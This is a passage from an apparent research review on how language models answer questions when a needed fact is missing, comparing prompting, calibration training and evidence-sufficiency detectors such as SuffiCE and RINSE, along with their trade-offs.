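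Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AbstentionBench*, a collection of questions that a model should decline to answer, for example because they omit necessary details or rest on a false premise. They found that reasoning training made models worse at declining on average, even in mathematics and science, and that larger models did little better than smaller ones. As Li and colleagues point out, though, the benchmark compares complete information with missing information and leaves out the states in between. It can't show whether a reasoning model becomes more likely to guess as it receives facts one at a time.

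One plausible cause is that training of this kind often rewards a correct final answer but gives no credit for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues blame this exam-style marking for guessing. Working step by step also gives a model more chances to fill in a missing step and then treat it as settled.

More reasoning can help too. On the scientist questions from Hu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled more of the facts it needed at high reasoning effort than at low, and it made fewer mistakes when it lacked one. But the model had to pick one of two names, so we can't tell whether it would also have declined to answer less often.

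Reasoning at length doesn't force a model to guess either. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11% came from a run at high effort. The results in *AbstentionBench* reflect how developers trained reasoning models up to 2025, and a developer that rewards a model for declining to answer could get a different result.

### Knowledge, willingness to guess and calibration

"More capable" covers at least three properties that can change separately. If a model answers a share *k* of questions correctly and has a guess rate of *g* on the rest, then:

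share of wrong answers = (1 − *k*) × *g*

Suppose an old model answers 30% of questions correctly from partial evidence and has a guess rate of 40%. It gives wrong answers to 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%, of all questions. Its replacement knows much more and answers 60% correctly, but its guess rate is 70%, so it also gives wrong answers to 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. If the guess rate had stayed at 40%, the extra knowledge would have cut wrong answers to 16%.

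The formula leaves out calibration because calibration doesn't change the number of errors. A reader could spot many of the errors if the model gave them low confidence, but almost none if it gave them high confidence, as Qwen2.5 14B did.

Of the three, knowledge is most clearly linked to capability. Kimi K2.6 answered 43% of the MuSiQue questions correctly across all evidence states, compared with 25% for Qwen3.5-4B. Willingness to guess varies so much between models of similar strength that it probably depends mostly on how developers train them. Larger Qwen2.5 models were worse calibrated than smaller ones, but the models that Li and colleagues tested showed no consistent trend.

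The stronger model did better in the comparison that comes closest to testing one missing link. When Pham and Tran removed one fact, wrong answers barely rose for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B but rose by 4.6 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison covers only two models, which differ in age and developer as well as size, and it doesn't show how confident each was in its wrong answers.

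## Can models be made to notice the missing link?

Whether a remedy works is useful evidence about why models fill gaps. Suppose a model invents a river for the clock question, but responds that the river is missing when instructed to use only the passages. It must already have been able to detect the gap. If instructions fail but a little training works, the model probably had some information about the gap but wasn't using it. If training fails too, the model may not detect the gap at all.

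Every remedy also needs a test on questions with complete evidence, because a model that declines every question never fills a gap, whether or not it has noticed one.

### Telling the model to stay within the evidence

A short instruction can sometimes prevent most unsupported claims. For *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote 30 cases with three questions each, such as whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the student needs and whether a 70% average is high enough. The reference material covers one, two or all three questions. When the prompt only labelled the text as reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered questions, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. When the prompt told the models to answer only from the material and point out what it didn't cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%.

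The starting rates are high partly because a claim counted as unsupported even if it was true, and the original prompt didn't forbid outside knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, including its own. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave similar rates with the instruction (2% and 9%) but found that 17% to 19% of the responses on covered parts still went beyond the material. Many of these overstated the material, for example by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no".

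These gaps were also easy to find, since the user asked about each part directly. A gap in the middle of a chain is harder to find. Nobody asks where Ada Renshaw was born, so a model has to work out that it needs her birthplace before it can notice that the passages don't mention it.

Instructions to abstain also work well when all the needed evidence is missing. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. When the models were told to abstain if the context was insufficient, and were given five related passages with none of the needed evidence, each model answered at most 1% of the questions in each dataset. When one passage supported a wrong answer, the models answered 41.6% of the questions under the same rule. Asking them to reason first about whether the context was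 sufficient only lowered this to 37.8%. A misleading passage seems to contain an answer, so a check for missing information doesn't catch it.

Neither test removes one link and leaves the rest. A test by Chen and colleagues comes closer, because its cases include HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions that lack a needed passage but keep related ones. The researchers told 12 models, from 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Each model answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the 300 cases with insufficient evidence. The average was 63.6%, compared with 86.1% for 300 cases with sufficient evidence, so the models detected some gaps but missed most of them.

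The contrast with Setiawan's result suggests that an instruction helps less when most of the evidence is present. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different models, prompts and questions. Rayeed and colleagues also tried an instruction on medical pages that name only a disease's family, and it didn't fix the problem. This fits the pattern, since those pages come close to giving the answer.

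Lathkar reports success with a "humility" prompt, meant to make a model admit what it doesn't know, but the comparison is faulty because it uses two different models. GPT-4o had a PHC of 0.538 with the prompt, and Sonnet had 0.656 without it. GPT-4o's own baseline was 0.564, so its PHC was only 0.026 lower with the prompt, a difference smaller than the standard error of either value. A lower PHC also wouldn't show that the model had noticed a gap.

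Some prompts mainly make a model more cautious. Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026), in *I Don't Know*, built a system called CERTA, which asks the model to be honest about its certainty and gives it a score for how similar the question and context are. On 30 multiple-choice questions with incomplete context, GPT-4.1's confident answers fell from 19 to 6. They also fell from 22 to 12 when the context contained the answer.

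Only six of the 30 questions were factual. The rest were about preferences, moral choices and whether the model agreed with the user, and "I don't know" can be the best reply to such questions even with full context. The similarity score is also poorly suited to detecting missing links, because a passage about the founder of the Corrick Clock Company is very similar to a question about that founder's birthplace, whether or not the passage names the town.

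### Training a model to predict its own success

Li and colleagues tried to train models to recognise when they had enough evidence. Their method, SuffiCE, gives a copy of the model the same answer-or-seek prompt as before and trains the copy so that its probability of choosing to answer matches the original model's success rate in each evidence state.

The training loss for one state is the cross-entropy between the success rate *p* and the confidence *c*:

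loss = −*p* log *c* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *c*)

Suppose the model gets one answer in ten right, so *p* is 0.1. A confidence of 0.7 gives a loss of 1.12, and a confidence of 0.1 gives the lowest possible loss, 0.33. A confidence of 0.01 raises the loss to 0.47. The method therefore penalises too much caution as well as too much confidence, which a simple reward for declining would not do.

SuffiCE lowered the Brier score by 20% to 60% across four models and three datasets. Part of that improvement came from correcting the overall level of confidence, which Platt scaling can also do. SuffiCE improved on Platt scaling by 5% to 28%. The table shows the changes for particular kinds of evidence, including the cases described earlier.

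| Question and evidence | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue chains, first two of three hops (average) | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Senate question, two preliminary facts | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Senate question, all three facts | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| New Zealand question, two preliminary facts | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| New Zealand question, all three facts | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
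| Hirschsprung case, history only | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Hirschsprung case, history and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Hirschsprung case, history, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

After training, the model's confidence stayed low until the deciding fact arrived. When it had two of the three MuSiQue paragraphs, its confidence stayed low if the final hop was missing and rose if it was included. The model is still too confident about the Hirschsprung case when given only the patient's history, but it no longer treats the X-ray as settling the diagnosis.

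The training could have taught the models a new skill or made them use information they already had. Its small scale favours the second explanation, at least in part. It used only 200 MuSiQue questions in 1,500 evidence states, and it adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

Li and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3.5-9B only on complete evidence. It did worse than SuffiCE on every measure and dataset, but on MuSiQue it still became better at responding to missing evidence, which it had never seen in training. The correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success was 0.36 before training and 0.39 after Platt scaling. It reached 0.53 with training on complete evidence and 0.67 with training on all the evidence states. The improvement from complete evidence alone would be unlikely if the model had no internal sign of a gap. The effect didn't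 appear on the hospital diagnosis cases, where the correlation stayed at 0.25.

The skill only partly carries over to new kinds of question. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on exam diagnoses and tested it on hospital ones, its AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.75, but its Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. The model had learned to expect the lower success rate of the exam cases, so it was underconfident on the hospital cases. A developer would need graded answers from the new setting to correct the model's overall confidence.

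### Training a model when to start answering

SuffiCE produces a score and leaves the answering model unchanged. Another approach trains the model to withhold its answer. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B four versions of the evidence for each question. The first is unrelated or weakly related to the question, the second lacks a needed fact, the third contains just enough to answer, and the fourth adds redundant text. The model should decline to answer when given either of the first two versions and answer when given either of the others.

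Their method scores each version by comparing the probability of the right answer with the probability of declining:

*s* = log P(answer) − log P(decline)

Training pushes *s* below zero by a set margin when a fact is missing and above zero by the same margin when the fact is added. Another term penalizes decreases in *s* when redundant text appears.

For comparison, they trained the same model in other ways on the same 2,400 questions. They trained one copy only on sufficient evidence, and it always answered. They trained another on all four versions, with a special token for declining but without the added terms that link one version to the next.

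| Result | Only sufficient evidence | Token for declining | Linked versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers on unanswerable questions | 77.8% | 10.1% | 9.5% |
| Started answering at the right version | 0% | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Kept answering after redundant text | 65.8% | 90.4% | 71.9% |
| F1 on answerable questions | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.584 |

The large improvement comes simply from showing the model insufficient evidence. Linking the versions adds only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance in a single training run. The model trained with linking also became less stable when it received redundant text, which is common in search results.

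The first column fits the view that training that rewards only answers leads to guessing. But Sato and colleagues don't report how often the original model declined, so we can't tell how much of the 77.8% came from their training. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop dataset, the linked version still gave unsupported answers to 18.0% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 4.2% on MuSiQue. Sato and colleagues attribute these errors to passages that mention the right names but lack the fact connecting them.

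### Checking the evidence before answering

A separate check could decide whether the model should answer at all. The simplest check blocks low-confidence answers, but Rayeed and colleagues found that this didn't fix the errors from family-only pages. It can't work well for every model, because some are as confident when wrong as when right. Qwen2.5 14B was nearly certain in both cases, so no cutoff would remove many of its errors without also removing correct answers.

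Joren and colleagues tested a method they call selective generation. A simple statistical model (a logistic regression) takes the language model's self-rated confidence and a label saying whether the context is sufficient, and predicts whether the answer will be wrong. The system withholds the answers with the highest predicted risk, so an insufficient label doesn't automatically block an answer. Among the answers the system gave, the share that were correct rose by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The gain is modest, and the method requires another model to label the context.

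Chen and colleagues tried to judge whether the passages were sufficient to answer a question without generating an answer. Their system, RINSE, adds three scores. The first measures whether each part of the question has a match in the passages, and the second measures whether any passage contains text that could be an answer. The third comes from the internal state of a 1.5-billion-parameter model after it reads the question with the five most relevant passages.

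Across six datasets, RINSE ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence 83.7% of the time. The best earlier method did so 74.6% of the time, and GPT-6 Luna, when asked whether the context was sufficient, did so 78.4% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-6 Luna because its yes/no labels often tied, and each tie counted as half a correct ranking.

The third score helps show whether models already register gaps. When asked directly whether the evidence was enough, a model of this size ranked the two sides correctly 56.9% of the time on MuSiQue, while the score from the internal state was correct 70.2% of the time. On HotpotQA, the difference was smaller, at 68.4% and 71.4%. These results support the earlier hidden-state evidence that models can hold information about a gap without expressing it in their replies.

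Confidence in a finished answer was a much worse guide to whether the evidence was complete. On NeoQA, a dataset of invented news events that the model couldn't have remembered, four methods that used a generated answer scored 50.3% to 52.0%, about the same as chance, while RINSE scored 77.3%.

### Traces left by edited evidence

A detector can score well on tests like these without following the chain of facts. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang et al., 2026) showed this with evidence that researchers edit to break a chain. Suppose one passage says that Ada Renshaw was born in Harnby and another names the river that runs through Harnby. Replacing "Harnby" with "Selwick" in only the river passage breaks the chain, but replacing it in both passages keeps the chain intact even though both have been edited.

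On 2,214 pairs from HotpotQA, a scorer distinguished original from broken evidence with an AUC of 0.997 without following the chain. It used a language model to measure how probable the words in each passage were, one passage at a time, and could identify the edited passages because they were slightly less natural. The real detectors scored between 0.732 and 0.998 on the same pairs, so a near-perfect score doesn't show that a detector follows the chain.

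The version with edits in both passages helps to separate sensitivity to the edits from sensitivity to the broken link. Han, Kang and colleagues trained one detector on the internal states of Qwen3.8-27B, using broken chains from MuSiQue. On HotpotQA, it preferred unedited evidence to edited but intact evidence in 93% of pairs. When the intact chain had two edited passages and the broken chain had one, the detector preferred the intact chain in 69% of pairs. When both chains had two edits, it did so in about 91%. The detector was therefore sensitive to both the edits and the broken link.

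In a further test that cancelled out the effect of individual passages, all 11 detectors responded to whether the linking names matched. But a simple program that checked whether the name in one passage was the title of the other got the highest possible score, so even this result doesn't prove that a detector reasons through the steps.

Removing a passage avoids editing the text but leaves other clues. On MuSiQue, a classifier using only surface features, such as length and shared words, reached an AUC of 0.922 when a hop was missing but only 0.568 when a name had been swapped.

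This warning applies most directly to the training results from Sato and colleagues, whose model may have learned to decline to answer when passages share fewer words with the question. SuffiCE is less vulnerable because its evidence states contain no edited text and nearly all have the same number of paragraphs. But it could still learn a shortcut, such as checking whether any paragraph contains a date when the question asks "when". Li and colleagues didn't test it on chains with swapped names.

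Chen and colleagues checked for several of these clues. RINSE still ranked 77.6% of pairs correctly on HotpotQA when both sides were equal on the word-overlap measure, and 83.5% on MuSiQue when the answer appeared on both sides. However, a classifier that saw the passages but not the question scored 75.9% on MuSiQue, so some clues remain.

The medical pages edited by Rayeed and colleagues could also have this problem. Deleting every sentence about a disease may leave a page that reads oddly, which could make a model decline to answer more often than if the disease's name were replaced. But the warning does little to weaken findings that models failed to notice a gap, because accidental clues should make gaps easier to detect. If anything, any such clues would make the untrained Qwen3.5-9B's confidence of 0.71 with a missing hop more striking.

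### Lost answers and extra searches

Most of these remedies also block answers that the model should give. The table compares this effect with the intended one. The last column gives the share of cases that must have bad evidence before a remedy blocks more answers that it should block than answers that it shouldn't. If a remedy cuts answers by *b* points when the evidence is bad and by *g* points when it is good, that share is *g*/(*b* + *g*).

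| Remedy | Answered with bad evidence | Answered with good evidence | Break-even share of bad evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, Llama 3.1 8B (Mohammadi) | 90% → 6% | 99% → 93% | 7% |
| Training with linked versions (Sato and colleagues) | 78% → 10% | 100% → 77% | 26% |
| RINSE as a filter for 12 models (Chen and colleagues) | 64% → 51% | 86% → 78% | 38% |
| Instruction, misleading passages (Setiawan) | 58% → 42% | 92% → 79% | 43% |
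| CERTA with GPT-4.1 (Di Scala and colleagues) | 63% → 20% | 73% → 40% | 43% |

The rows can't be used to rank the remedies because they involve different questions and kinds of bad evidence. The training row also compares two trained models rather than one model before and after training. Still, the instruction in Mohammadi's test dealt with the most visible gaps, and it is the only remedy with almost no downside, and none for Claude Haiku 4.5.

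In Setiawan's test, the abstention rule stopped the models from giving 378 answers when the context was good, but 54.2% of those answers would have been wrong. The rule therefore blocked about 173 correct answers over 3,000 attempts. Stricter checks block far more answers. When the system also withheld any answer that conflicted with what the model confidently remembered, it answered only 13.3% of the questions with misleading passages, but also only 33.4% of those with good ones.

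Better confidence scores can reduce this trade-off, because a system can withhold the least certain answers first. For Qwen3.5-9B on MuSiQue, SuffiCE raised the share of right answers from 55% to 69% in the most confident tenth of cases, and from 39% to 43% in the most confident half. The trained model would still give many wrong answers, because most of these cases lack a needed fact or are too hard for it.

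A system that searches again instead of declining spends more time and money. Li and colleagues prepared all their evidence in advance, so they didn't measure how many extra searches SuffiCE would cause. One likely problem is unnecessary searching. On the New Zealand question, the trained model's confidence is only 0.34 even with all three facts, in line with its low success rate. A system that searched until confidence passed 0.5 would keep looking after it had found everything it needed.

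A low score from a method that predicts success could mean either that a fact is missing or that the question is too hard for the model. RINSE evaluates the evidence separately from the model that answers, so it could in principle be used to decide when a system that searches repeatedly should stop. It takes a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, compared with 150 to 855 milliseconds for a short answer from the larger models that Chen and colleagues tested. But they used RINSE only to decide whether a model should answer, which reduced generation time by 13.3%. They didn't test it in a system that searches repeatedly.
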